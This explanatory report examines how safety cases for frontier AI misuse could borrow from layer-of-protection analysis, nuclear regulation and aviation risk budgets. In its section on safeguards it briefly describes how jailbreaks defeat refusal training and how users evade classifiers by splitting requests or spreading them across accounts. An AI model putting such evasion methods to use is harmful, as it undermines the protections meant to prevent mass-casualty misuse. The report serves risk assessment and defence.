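# Tolerable risk and safeguard credit in safety cases for rare, severe AI misuse

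## Safety cases, misuse safeguards and why rare events are hard to argue about

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Nuclear, aviation and railway companies have written safety cases for decades. Since about 2024, researchers and companies have tried to write them for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. One harm these cases have to address is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to help carry out an attack, for instance with a biological weapon. Developers try to prevent this with safeguards, which are measures that make it harder to use a model for serious harm. If a model could help with a mass-casualty attack, its developer has to argue that the risk remaining with safeguards in place is low enough. This is hard to do well because such attacks are rare and nobody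 has good measurements of how often people attempt them or how often they would succeed.

### The parts of a safety case

The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance traditionally meant following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow every rule without examining whether its own plant was safe (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). The safety case made the company responsible for that examination. A reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the company has argued convincingly that it is safe. The argument has to be about outcomes, so following a standard or running the best available tests is not enough.

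Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts, and illustrate them with a sketch for an imaginary AI model:

- The claim (they call it the objective) is what the developer sets out to show. In the sketch, the model must have a probability below 10⁻⁷ a year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. That is less than one such event in ten million years. They offer the figure only as an illustration.
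- The argument explains why the claim follows from the evidence. Here it runs through a set of dangerous capabilities, and the developer argues that the model has none of them.
- The evidence includes test results, the opinions of experts on which capabilities matter, and a report by outsiders who attacked the system.
- The scope states the conditions under which all this holds. The imaginary model is open to anyone with a free online account, and the case expires once the model has improved by more than a set margin.

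Most of the difficulty in a safety case is in the argument. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues build theirs mainly from two kinds of step. In decomposition, the developer splits a broad claim into narrower ones. For example, the developer argues that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it poses none through any of the attack routes on a list. In substitution, the developer replaces an untestable claim with a testable one, such as replacing the claim that a model is poor at finding software vulnerabilities with the claim that it fails a suite of vulnerability-finding exercises. Decomposition depends on the list being complete, and substitution depends on the exercises resembling real vulnerability-finding. Goemans and colleagues also ask developers to write down "defeaters", the specific reasons why a claim might be false despite the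 evidence.

Some safety engineers are unhappy with how AI researchers have borrowed the method. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release, when the developer tests a finished model and reports that it found nothing wrong. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions its makers took throughout development, and that a clean test flight is only one part of the case. Others have long criticised the method itself for giving false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

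Developers have adopted safety cases with some caution. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among the company's new internal processes. In guidelines for model training that The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company called them "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. Both documents are mainly about models that misbehave on their own, so they give developers little guidance on how to argue about misuse.

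### Inability and safeguards

The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability case, in which the developer argues that the model could not provide dangerous help even with every safeguard switched off. The developer tests the model on proxy tasks for the dangerous capability and treats poor results as evidence that the model lacks it. Goemans and colleagues chose this form because it is the best understood.

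An inability case stops working once the model has a dangerous capability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, says that the case must then rest on explicit measures to keep bad actors from accessing that capability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly requires safeguards for a model with "High" capability, meaning that it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm. These safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk before OpenAI deploys the model.

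An inability case is mostly about the model, which the developer can study in its own laboratory, although users may get more out of the model than its testers did. The Google DeepMind report cites work in which tools and better prompting raised scores on one cybersecurity test by up to twenty times. In a safeguards case, the developer has already granted that the model could help with misuse, so the argument is about people, some of them persistent, who will look for a way round the defences for as long as the model is available. They will also share what they find. A new jailbreak, a trick for getting a model to answer requests that it should refuse, can make the safety case false overnight even though the developer has changed nothing. That is why *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, asks developers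 for a plan to reassess their safeguards regularly after release.

Developers usually rely on four safeguards against misuse. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Input and output classifiers are separate models that check each request and answer and block the dangerous ones. Identity checks tie each account to a real person, so that a banned user can't easily open another. Patching means finding jailbreaks, often by paying outsiders to report them, and retraining the model and its classifiers to resist them. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, some of them at the AI Security Institute, assume all four in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). Other barriers are outside the developer's control. For example, companies that synthesise DNA screen orders against a database of dangerous sequences.

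Every item on the list has known weaknesses. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an association of AI developers, notes that jailbreaks can get past refusal training, and that users can slip past classifiers by breaking a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces or spreading it over several accounts. The outside barriers matter, according to the Forum, because if another developer releases an equally capable model without safeguards, an attacker can use that one. The attacker may still need to buy DNA. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that scientists built a synthetic horsepox virus in 2017 from made-to-order DNA that cost about $100,000. Horsepox is harmless to people but closely related to smallpox.

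### Frequency, failure probability, expected harm and uplift

Four quantities come up whenever anyone tries to put numbers on such a case, and a small invented example is enough to define them.

Yearly frequency is the average number of times something happens in a year. Suppose people make 2 serious attempts a year at some kind of attack, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. Successful attacks then have a frequency of 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 a year, or one in 50 years on average. A successful attack could come in any year, and if the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one success in any given decade is about 18%.

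The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a protective measure fails when it is needed. If a new safeguard against those 2 attempts fails one time in ten, the frequency of successful attacks drops from 0.02 to 0.002 a year, or one in 500 years. Layer of protection analysis, which process industries use to decide whether a plant has enough protection, consists largely of multiplications like this.

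The sum is easy, but the 0.1 is harder to justify. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that engineers can take the figure for hardware from measured random failures, whereas software fails systematically. A worn valve sticks only some of the time, but a software fault produces the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. For software, engineers have therefore relied on strict development methods more than on counting failures. Jailbreaks look more like software faults. If a safeguard stops nine out of ten testers and the tenth publishes the method that worked, the safeguard may then stop almost nobody.

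Expected harm is the frequency of an event multiplied by the average harm it causes. If each successful attack in the first example kills 1,000 people on average, the expected harm is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 deaths a year. An accident that happens twice a year and kills 10 people each time has the same expected harm. Many people would not regard the two as equally bad, but a developer that states its risk only as expected harm treats them as if they were, without arguing for it.

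Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the harm done, that comes from using the model. Suppose there are two attempts a year, and the chance of success is 1% without the model and 1.5% with it. The frequency of successful attacks rises from 0.02 to 0.03 a year. At 1,000 deaths per attack, expected deaths rise from 20 to 30 a year, so the model adds 10. Clymer and colleagues define uplift as expected damage with the safeguarded model minus expected damage with no model. Their calculation holds the number of attempts fixed. If access to the model also led more people to try, the true increase would be larger.

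### Why rare attacks are hard to argue about

The most obvious problem is the lack of precedents. According to Transformer, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare, and the deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. This record is thin evidence for a safety case. If no event of some kind has occurred in *T* years, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its frequency is below about 3/*T* a year. Fifty years without a mass-casualty biological attack are therefore compatible with a true frequency of up to 0.06 a year, or one attack in about 17 years. Supporting the figure of 10⁻⁷ in Buhl and colleagues' sketch from the record alone would require about 30 million years without an event.

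Even a long record would come from a world without the model in question. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), which generally favors numerical methods, warns that past failures may be a poor guide when AI capabilities are advancing quickly. This is a particular concern for misuse because people have seldom had both the desire to commit mass murder and the skill to do it with a pathogen. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in an essay quoted by Transformer that powerful AI could supply the skill to people who have only the motive. If he is right, such attacks have been rare partly because of a barrier that the model would lower.

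The size of the harm is as uncertain as its frequency. The anthrax letters killed five people, and the Aum Shinrikyo cult's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14. Amodei fears attacks that kill millions. The death toll from a single plot can also vary widely depending on how it is carried out. Transformer reports that Aum Shinrikyo could have killed hundreds of people, and potentially thousands, if it had sprayed the sarin as an aerosol, as it first planned, instead of letting the liquid leak from punctured bags.

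With a spread this wide, the average depends heavily on how likely the worst case is assumed to be. If 99 successful attacks in 100 kill 10 people each and the remaining one kills a million, the expected harm is about 10,000 deaths per attack, nearly all of it from the extreme case, which nobody has ever observed. If an expert decides that the extreme case is one in 1,000 rather than one in 100, the expected harm falls to about 1,000 deaths, based on a guess that no available data could confirm or refute.

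The evidence that developers do collect measures stages that come before the harm. No one can ethically ask an amateur to build a biological weapon with a model's help, so developers use substitutes, such as the multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen in the Google DeepMind report. Transformer adds that most tests of biological risk cover design and production in the laboratory, and that researchers understand less about the operational side, which is where Aum Shinrikyo went wrong. Tests of safeguards measure an even earlier stage. If a tester needs 40 hours to extract a set of forbidden answers, the developer learns something about the safeguards, but not what fraction of real attackers would put in 40 hours, or how many of those would go on to kill anyone. Each link from the test to the attack needs its own side-claim, supported mostly by expert opinion.

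Researchers who know these difficulties still disagree about whether to use numbers. Goemans and colleagues set a qualitative threshold, "no unacceptable cyber risk", because they thought that linking test results to a numerical threshold would suggest more rigour than the field has. Buhl and colleagues used a figure of 10⁻⁷ a year in their sketch. Marie Buhl co-wrote both papers, which appeared within weeks of each other.

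There are at least four views on how to proceed. One is to set a tolerable yearly frequency for each kind of catastrophe, estimate how often people will attempt it, and show that the safeguards together keep the frequency of success within that limit. Another is to measure how much time and skill it takes to get past the safeguards and ask how many would-be attackers would make that effort. Many developers instead use capability tiers, requiring stronger safeguards for more dangerous abilities and relying on experts to judge when the safeguards are good enough. Others reject frequency reasoning for deliberate attacks altogether, arguing that an attacker, unlike a faulty valve, studies the defences and picks the weakest point.

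## How process industries give credit to layers of protection

Chemical companies also have to show that severe accidents will be rare enough, and many use layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, to do it. An analyst estimates how often something goes wrong at a plant, works out how often the plant's protections would fail to stop it, and compares the result with the highest frequency the company will accept. Several companies developed versions of the method in the 1990s, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, published the first textbook in 2001. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, estimate that engineers have probably done several million LOPAs. Bridges and Dowell, the textbook's principal authors, now work for a process-safety consultancy and are unhappy with much of how companies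 use the method.

### From a cause to a yearly frequency

A LOPA deals with one scenario at a time, pairing one cause with one consequence. In one scenario for a petrol tank, the cause is a failure of the level control, the system that stops the filling when the tank is full. The consequence is burning petrol spreading across the site.

The analyst starts with the initiating event frequency, the number of times a year that the cause occurs. Suppose the level control fails 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The site has two protection layers, which are safeguards that can each stop the scenario without help. When the level gets too high, an alarm sounds and an operator closes a valve. This fails 0.1 of the time. If the petrol overflows anyway, a dike around the tank should contain it, and this fails 0.01 of the time. The fire then has a frequency of

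0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year,

or one in 10,000 years.

The analyst compares this with the tolerable event frequency, which is the highest yearly frequency of the outcome that the company has decided in advance to accept. If the tolerable frequency is 0.00001 a year, the fire, at 0.0001 a year, is ten times too frequent. The company can improve an existing layer or add a new one, which would have to fail at most 0.00001 ÷ 0.0001 = 0.1 of the time.

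Engineers call the risk reduction that an analyst may claim for a layer its credit. A layer that fails 0.1 of the time gets a tenfold credit, and one that fails 0.01 of the time gets a hundredfold credit. In general form, the calculation is

*f* = *F* × *E* × *M* × *PFD*₁ × *PFD*₂ × … × *PFD*ₙ

where *f* is the frequency of the harmful outcome, *F* is the initiating event frequency and each *PFD* is one layer's probability of failure on demand. If the tolerable event frequency is *T*, a new layer needs a failure probability of at most *T* ÷ *f*.

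*E* and *M* are optional. *E* is the probability of an enabling condition, a circumstance without which the cause would do no harm. Bridges and colleagues give the example of a water pipe in Houston whose electric heating loses power once a year. The pipe can freeze only in freezing weather, which Houston has for about one week a year, so the analyst multiplies by 1/52, or about 0.02. *M* stands for conditional modifiers, which are probabilities about what happens once the protections have failed, such as the chance that spilled fuel ignites or that somebody is nearby. *F* is the only frequency in the formula. Multiplying two frequencies would give an answer in units of "per year squared", which is meaningless here.

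The formula also goes wrong when a layer has to act very often. Suppose a layer has a failure probability of 0.01, is tested once a year, and has to act ten times a year. The formula gives 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 accidents a year. But a layer that breaks λ times a year and is tested every *t* years is broken for about λ*t* ÷ 2 of the time on average. A failure probability of 0.01 with yearly tests therefore means the layer breaks only 0.02 times a year. If somebody repairs it after each accident, there can't be more accidents than breakdowns. Bridges and colleagues tell analysts to start from the breakdown rate, here 0.02 a year, whenever a layer has to act more than twice as often as engineers test it.

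Most accidents have several possible causes, and treating each one separately can understate how much protection a plant needs. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) shows this with a petrol tank that ships fill 50 times a year. (Colin Chambers works for the Health and Safety Executive, or HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator.) The tank can overflow for five reasons. The gauge may stick, operators may open the valves to the wrong tank or miscalculate the space left, the ship may pump too much, or a valve may fail to close. Operators who pick the wrong tank once in 200 fillings do so 50 × 0.005 = 0.25 times a year. Chambers multiplies this by 0.8 for ignition, by 0.03 for the calm weather that lets a large vapour cloud form, and by 0.1 for the chance that each of three existing layers fails. The result is 6 × 10⁻⁶ a year.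 His tolerable frequency is 10⁻⁷, so a new layer would have to fail at most 0.017 of the time. None of the other causes alone requires a better layer. The five together give about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, so the new layer must fail at most 0.0046 of the time, a limit nearly four times stricter than the one set by the worst cause alone.

### Which safeguards count

Many of a plant's safeguards get no credit in a LOPA. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009) requires every layer credited at a British fuel depot to be effective, independent and auditable. The group brought together regulators and industry specialists after an explosion at the Buncefield depot in 2005. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) cites a similar list from the process industry's standard that adds dependability.

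A layer has to detect the danger, determine the response and carry it out in time, without help from another layer. A level sensor and alarm therefore form a complete layer only with an operator who hears the alarm, knows what it means and has a working valve to close. The layer also has to prevent the specific consequence being analysed. The dike in the tank example gets a hundredfold credit because it holds burning liquid, but it would get none if the consequence were an explosion of petrol vapour, which drifts over the wall. In that case, with the alarm as the only remaining layer and the same tolerable frequency, the company would need a new layer that fails at most 0.1% of the time.

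Independence means that whatever caused the problem must not also disable the layer, and that one layer's failure must not bring down another. Suppose the alarm in the tank example takes its reading from the same gauge as the level control. When the gauge sticks, the control keeps filling the tank and the alarm stays silent. The Process Safety Leadership Group allows no credit for such an alarm, so the calculation becomes

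0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year.

This is 100 times the tolerable frequency, so the new layer must now fail no more than 1% of the time instead of 10%, even though nobody has removed any equipment.

Enabling conditions can lead to the same mistake. If freezing weather cuts the power to the Houston pipe, the power always fails when it is freezing, and the factor of 0.02 no longer applies.

Crediting layers that share parts takes more detailed analysis. In the simplest kind of LOPA, two layers with any common part count as one. The Process Safety Leadership Group also permits "sufficient" independence, but the analyst must then study in detail how each part can fail. Bridges and colleagues are stricter and say engineers should switch to other methods, such as fault trees, when layers are not independent. They have seen companies count one shutdown system, with two sensors and two valves wired to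 a single controller, as two separate layers. This lowers the calculated risk, even though both "layers" would fail if the controller did.

A layer is dependable if its designers have dealt with both random breakdowns and systematic failures, such as the software faults that Khlaaf describes. It is auditable if somebody can check that it still works, which means regular tests for a valve and drills for an operator. Bridges and colleagues report that most companies have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms.

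Pressure relief valves, which let gas out of a vessel before it bursts, show why these checks matter. Data that several companies pooled for a later textbook showed that relief valves failed 0.1% to 2% of the time. But workers had left a nearby isolation valve closed 1% to 4% of the time, despite a tag telling them to keep it open, and a relief valve cannot work when that valve is closed. The textbook committee therefore credited this arrangement with only a tenfold reduction in risk until the site could show by independent audit that workers made this mistake less than 0.5% of the time, or installed something better than a tag.

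### Powers of ten

Analysts usually round the numbers in a LOPA to the nearest power of ten. One reason is that rounding makes it easier to compare hundreds or thousands of risks, as a former ExxonMobil engineer explains in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*.

A more basic reason, according to Bridges and colleagues, is that the data can't support anything finer. Failure probabilities for one type of component might range from 0.1 to 0.001 with an average of 0.008. Writing 0.008 suggests more precision than the data have, so Bridges and colleagues would write 10⁻² and add that the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. This also makes the arithmetic simple, because multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents. The tank example is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and they remark that such sums don't require software.

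They then assume the answer is about as uncertain as the most uncertain number used to calculate it. This is optimistic, because it assumes that errors in different numbers tend to cancel out. At a real plant, the same managers and maintenance crews look after every layer, so a badly run site is likely to have all its numbers wrong in the same direction. If each of the three numbers in the tank example is three times worse than the analyst thinks, the fire is 27 times as frequent, at 0.0027 a year.

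### Credit caps

The method caps the credit for some types of layer, however well they have performed. These caps are its clearest departure from ordinary statistics, in which enough good results would eventually justify any claim.

The best-known limits apply to ordinary control systems, the equipment and people that run a plant from day to day. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, an analyst may not claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for such a system, which is about one failure in eleven years. The level control in the tank example, with one failure in ten years, is close to this limit. If the ordinary control system also serves as a protection layer, for instance by sounding an alarm, the analyst may claim at most a tenfold credit for that layer, including the operator's response.

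According to the Process Safety Leadership Group, the limit on the failure rate separates systems that a company designs and manages to the standard from those that it does not. Companies often make small changes to the hardware or software of an ordinary control system without the checks required for a safety system, so the system may have changed since its performance was recorded. For this reason the group does not let a company claim a failure rate lower than the limit, even if the company's own records show better performance.

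Chambers and Pearson explain why the limit has to apply to the whole system. A sensor might fail 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, a controller 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ times and a valve 5 × 10⁻⁶ times. Each rate is lower than the limit allows, but the system needs all three parts to work, so their rates add up to 10⁻⁵ failures an hour, which is exactly the limit.

A company that needs more credit than this can install a safety instrumented system. This is a set of sensors, logic and valves, separate from the ordinary controls, that shuts the process down when it becomes dangerous. IEC 61511 and its parent standard for all industries, IEC 61508, sort the functions of these systems into four safety integrity levels, or SILs:

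| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

In Chambers's example, the worst single cause requires a SIL 1 system (0.017), and all five together require SIL 2 (0.0046). A higher level also requires more rigorous development and maintenance, so a company can't earn SIL 2 with a good test record alone. Bridges and colleagues doubt that many systems deserve their rating. Engineers usually calculate the level from the instruments and leave out human mistakes, such as forgetting to switch the system back on after maintenance. Because of those mistakes, a system rated SIL 3 may perform like SIL 1.

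Claims about people also have limits, although these are less clear-cut. HSE's specialists regard an error rate of 0.001 as very low for an operator and want strong evidence for it, including an analysis of the task, regular audits of the person doing it and a record of past performance. They note that an operator's reliability changes from hour to hour with fatigue, stress and the time of night. Bridges and colleagues let an analyst count any one work group, such as a shift of operators, only once in a scenario.

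Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is particularly cautious about computer-based safety systems because they are too complex for the traditional methods of assessing reliability and more vulnerable to systematic failure, including cyberattack. Under its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a company can normally claim a failure probability no lower than about 0.3 for such a system, which is roughly a threefold credit. ONR chose 0.3 so that a company wanting even a tenfold credit would clearly have to justify it in full.

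To justify the system, the company shows that it developed it to a high standard throughout, and a team independent of the supplier then examines the finished product for faults. ONR recommends statistical testing as additional evidence but wants the case for the software to rest mainly on analysis of the design. With all this in place, ONR thinks 0.0001 is the best figure a company can currently justify for any single computer-based safety system, though it accepts that better software engineering could change that.

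ONR also limits the credit a company may claim by combining several minor systems. If three such systems each had a failure probability of 0.3 and failed independently, the probability of all three failing together would be 0.027. But it is difficult to tell whether a single software fault could defeat all three, so ONR wants the combined claim for such systems in any one accident sequence to be no better than about 0.1. The classifiers and refusal training that protect an AI model are also complex software, and a developer who multiplies their failure rates together is making the same kind of claim.

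### Fuel depots after Buncefield

In December 2005 a petrol tank at Buncefield overflowed for about 26 minutes before the vapour caught fire and exploded. Twenty large tanks burned for five days. Nobody died, but the explosion happened early on a Sunday morning, and Bridges and colleagues think many people could have died on a working day. They put the cost at around £1 billion. They doubt that a layer of protection analysis beforehand would have helped much. Engineers did not expect petrol vapour to explode in the open, so most analysts would have assumed that an overflow would lead to a fire inside the dike, and would have dismissed the protections that sites have today as excessive.

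After the explosion, a task group of regulators and companies recommended that fuel depots use LOPA to decide how reliable their overfill protection should be. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of the resulting studies for HSE, seven of them in detail. The most common fault was that analysts had copied numbers from tables in the standard, which give only suggested ranges, without showing that the numbers fitted the site. Several studies claimed better performance than the caps allow. In many, two supposedly independent layers appeared to share a gauge or a controller. None of the 15 explained how the analyst had looked for causes, and only one tested how much the answer would change if an assumption were wrong.

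Analysts also counted the same advantage several times. Some used the small number of people working at the site to lower the chance that anyone would be nearby, and then used it again to lower the chance that anyone would die. One company multiplied its result by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures. Chambers and colleagues would allow neither factor, and removing both makes the company's estimated accident frequency ten times as high. Another company recommended no further protection for a jet-fuel tank. The reviewers found enough possible errors to suggest that the tank needed a SIL 1 system or better, and the company later decided to install a SIL 2 system.

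The reviewers knew the sites only from the companies' documents, so some of these faults may be sound decisions that were poorly explained. Despite the errors, 11 of the 15 studies recommended adding a safety instrumented system or replacing an existing alarm with one, which the reviewers considered sensible given how uncertain the numbers were.

British depots submitted new studies after the Process Safety Leadership Group published its guidance at the end of 2009. Chambers and Pearson found that the supporting evidence had improved somewhat, but many of the old problems remained. One study described an operator reading a tank gauge and a colleague checking the reading by measuring the tank by hand. The analyst gave each an error rate of 0.001 and multiplied them to get a combined rate of one in a million. But two people who work together tend to make related mistakes, and in some cases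 a second check adds nothing. Some companies justified a low chance of ignition with data from blowouts on offshore oil platforms. One engineer did not know where his company's error rates had come from and could remember only that it had always used them.

### The originators' retrospective

Bridges and colleagues see that companies across the industry often take a failure probability from a book and then neglect the maintenance and testing that would make it true. Companies also learn less than they could from near misses, which include every time someone finds a layer of protection broken. Bridges and colleagues think a company should report between 20 and 100 near misses for every accident, but the industry reports about two.

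They are especially critical of enabling conditions and conditional modifiers. When a result comes out too high, some analysts add these factors until it meets the target. Others apply them correctly in form but overlook a hidden failure. Suppose a reaction takes eight hours and is dangerous without cooling during only two of them. An analyst might count only the cooling failures that happen in those two hours. But if the cooling failed earlier and nobody noticed, the reaction will still run out of control when the dangerous period begins. Chambers accepts this adjustment if operators check the equipment beforehand. Bridges and colleagues also accept it in principle, but have seen so many people get it wrong that they advise against using it in a LOPA at all.

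They also complain that, in their experience, companies overestimate risk more often than they underestimate it. Some of LOPA's originators first needed it to resist early standards that would have required expensive safety systems regardless of what a plant already had. The originators expected engineers to use LOPA on 1% to 5% of the scenarios found in a safety review, mainly the confusing ones. Some of their clients now insist on using it for every scenario, which leaves less time to look for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

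Bridges and colleagues direct their most serious criticism at very small numbers, citing the record of nuclear power. By their account, companies seeking a reactor licence had to show that the core would melt down no more than once in a million years, and hundreds of analyses reached that figure. The world's reactors have since accumulated about 9,000 years of operation, in which the predicted rate would give 0.009 meltdowns. Bridges and colleagues count eight, or five without the three that they say took place in countries that restrict the press. That gives a frequency between about 6 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, which they round to a thousand times the prediction.

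The comparison is rough. The 9,000 years comes from multiplying the number of reactors now running by their average age, which leaves out every reactor that has closed, including those that melted down. Nobody can check the three unpublished cases. But even with 20,000 years of operation and only the five published meltdowns, the frequency would be 250 times the prediction.

Bridges and colleagues conclude that any calculated frequency below 10⁻⁴ a year is "meaningless and not supportable", because at that level mistakes by the same few operators and maintenance workers probably outweigh everything in the calculation. They admit that they cannot prove how fast the uncertainty grows. But if they are right, the tolerable frequency of 10⁻⁵ in the tank example is too low for anyone to demonstrate. The 10⁻⁷ used in both Chambers's example and Buhl and colleagues' sketch of an AI safety case is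 a thousand times below the limit. Bridges and colleagues advise distrusting the numbers and relying on LOPA to compare one protection with another. In the tank example, an engineer could then defend giving the alarm its own gauge, which restores a tenfold credit, without claiming to know how often the site will burn.

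## The case for a numerical risk budget

A risk budget is a total amount of tolerable risk, fixed in advance and divided among everything that could cause the harm. Supporters of budgets for AI misuse start from the fact that a company releasing a dangerous model accepts some level of risk whether or not it states one. They don't have to believe that anyone can measure how often people will attempt a biological attack. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) complain that developers set this level of risk implicitly, through the safeguards they choose, so most outsiders can't tell what it is. They warn that without a stated limit, risk can keep rising as models improve and safeguards become less adequate.

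### From a tolerable risk to thresholds

Campos and his co-authors, nearly all of them at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, would prefer developers to state their risk tolerance as probability times severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, they accept a yearly probability for an event described in words, such as a 10% chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

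Nobody can measure such a probability directly, so it is translated into two things that a developer can measure. A key risk indicator is a sign of danger, usually the model's score on a test of some harmful ability. A key control indicator is a sign of how well the safeguards work, such as the number of conversations a month in which users jailbreak the model. The developer sets thresholds for these indicators in pairs. If the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must meet the paired control threshold.

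In their fictional example, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, must maintain "security level 3", a grade for how hard the model is to steal. This rule is meant to keep the chance of causing $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. They admit in a footnote that linking such a rule to a level of risk is still difficult. Security level 3 also protects only against theft. A developer worried about misuse by its own customers would need a threshold for jailbreaks instead.

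A risk model links the three numbers by describing, step by step, how the ability leads to the harm and giving each step a probability. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts for many of these probabilities. For instance, a panel could say which hacking tasks an AI model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. A score on those tasks would then help estimate the risk outside the laboratory.

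Any two of the three numbers determine the third. If the tolerable risk and the safeguards are fixed, they limit how capable the model can be. Campos and colleagues think this is usually the case, because developers have few safeguards against the most serious risks. A company that can't reach the control threshold has to pause development. They want companies to do most of this work before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to decide that a finished model is safe enough.

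### How to divide a total

Campos and colleagues allow a developer to divide its risk budget unevenly. A company that concentrates on coding might give cyberattacks a larger share, leaving less for other risks. Even though civil aviation divided its budget equally, people misread the result.

The best-known number in aviation safety is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, traces it to the certification of Concorde:

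1. In the 1960s, British regulators put the frequency of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. They estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of these accidents, and reasoned that a new design should do no worse. This gave systems a total of 10⁻⁷ per hour.
3. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check it against this total was impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible system failures that would be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

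The European advisory text *AMJ 25.1309* presents the accident rate in the first step as historical evidence. The tolerable risk therefore started from the level of safety aviation had already achieved. The figure of 100 failures in the third step was an assumption that made the arithmetic manageable.

Campos and colleagues cite 10⁻⁹ per flight hour as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and convert it to one in 114,155 years of continuous flying. But the FAA applies the figure separately to each failure that could cause such an accident. For 100 such failures, the combined limit is one accident in about 1,140 years of continuous flying, and that excludes accidents caused by pilots, weather or anything else besides system failures. The FAA also says that the figures are not goals for the accident rate. A manufacturer that calculates 10⁻⁹ for a failure doesn't comply if experience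 suggests that the failure can happen.

An AI developer that took 10⁻⁹ as its total would thus be a hundred times stricter than the rule it was copying. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, do something close to this. They propose certifying AI systems against a budget of 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour, and then divide that budget again among the conditions in which a system might fail. Their formula is

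ω₁*P*₁ + ω₂*P*₂ + … + ω*ₖP*ₖ ≤ δ

where δ is the budget, each *P* is the chance of failure under one condition, and each ω is the weight for how often the system meets that condition. Their example is a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. Its camera has to cope with glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. Suppose glare is present for 10% of operating hours, scratches for 1% and noise for all of them. The regulator could then allow failure rates of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under glare, 3 × 10⁻⁸ with scratches and 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ from noise, because 0.1 × 3 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 3 × 10⁻⁸ + 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁻⁹. The rarest condition gets the loosest limit.

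A misuse budget could use this formula, with the yearly attempts by each kind of attacker as the weights. The accompanying testing method wouldn't carry over, because Levy and Perl sample random disturbances and explicitly exclude hostile attackers. Even for cars, their sample-size inequality would require more than 10¹⁸ samples to show a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence.

Dividing a budget among scenarios has an important advantage over multiplying the failure probabilities of layers, because scenario frequencies add up to the right expected number of accidents even if the scenarios are related. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) treats a system's risk as the sum of the risks from its data, hardware and models, and explicitly does not claim that the three are independent. The total is still wrong if a scenario is left out. It also has to be fixed before it is divided. Otherwise,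 a company that may allow 0.0001 attacks a year for each scenario, and is free to define the scenarios, can split one into ten and give itself ten times the risk.

Misuse makes it harder to divide a risk budget among products. Suppose a company sells an ordinary chatbot and a research tool for biologists. Someone planning an attack will probably use whichever has weaker safeguards, so the risk depends mostly on that product. A cautious company would estimate each product's risk as if every attacker tried it, then add the estimates. This counts the same people twice, but it can't understate the total.

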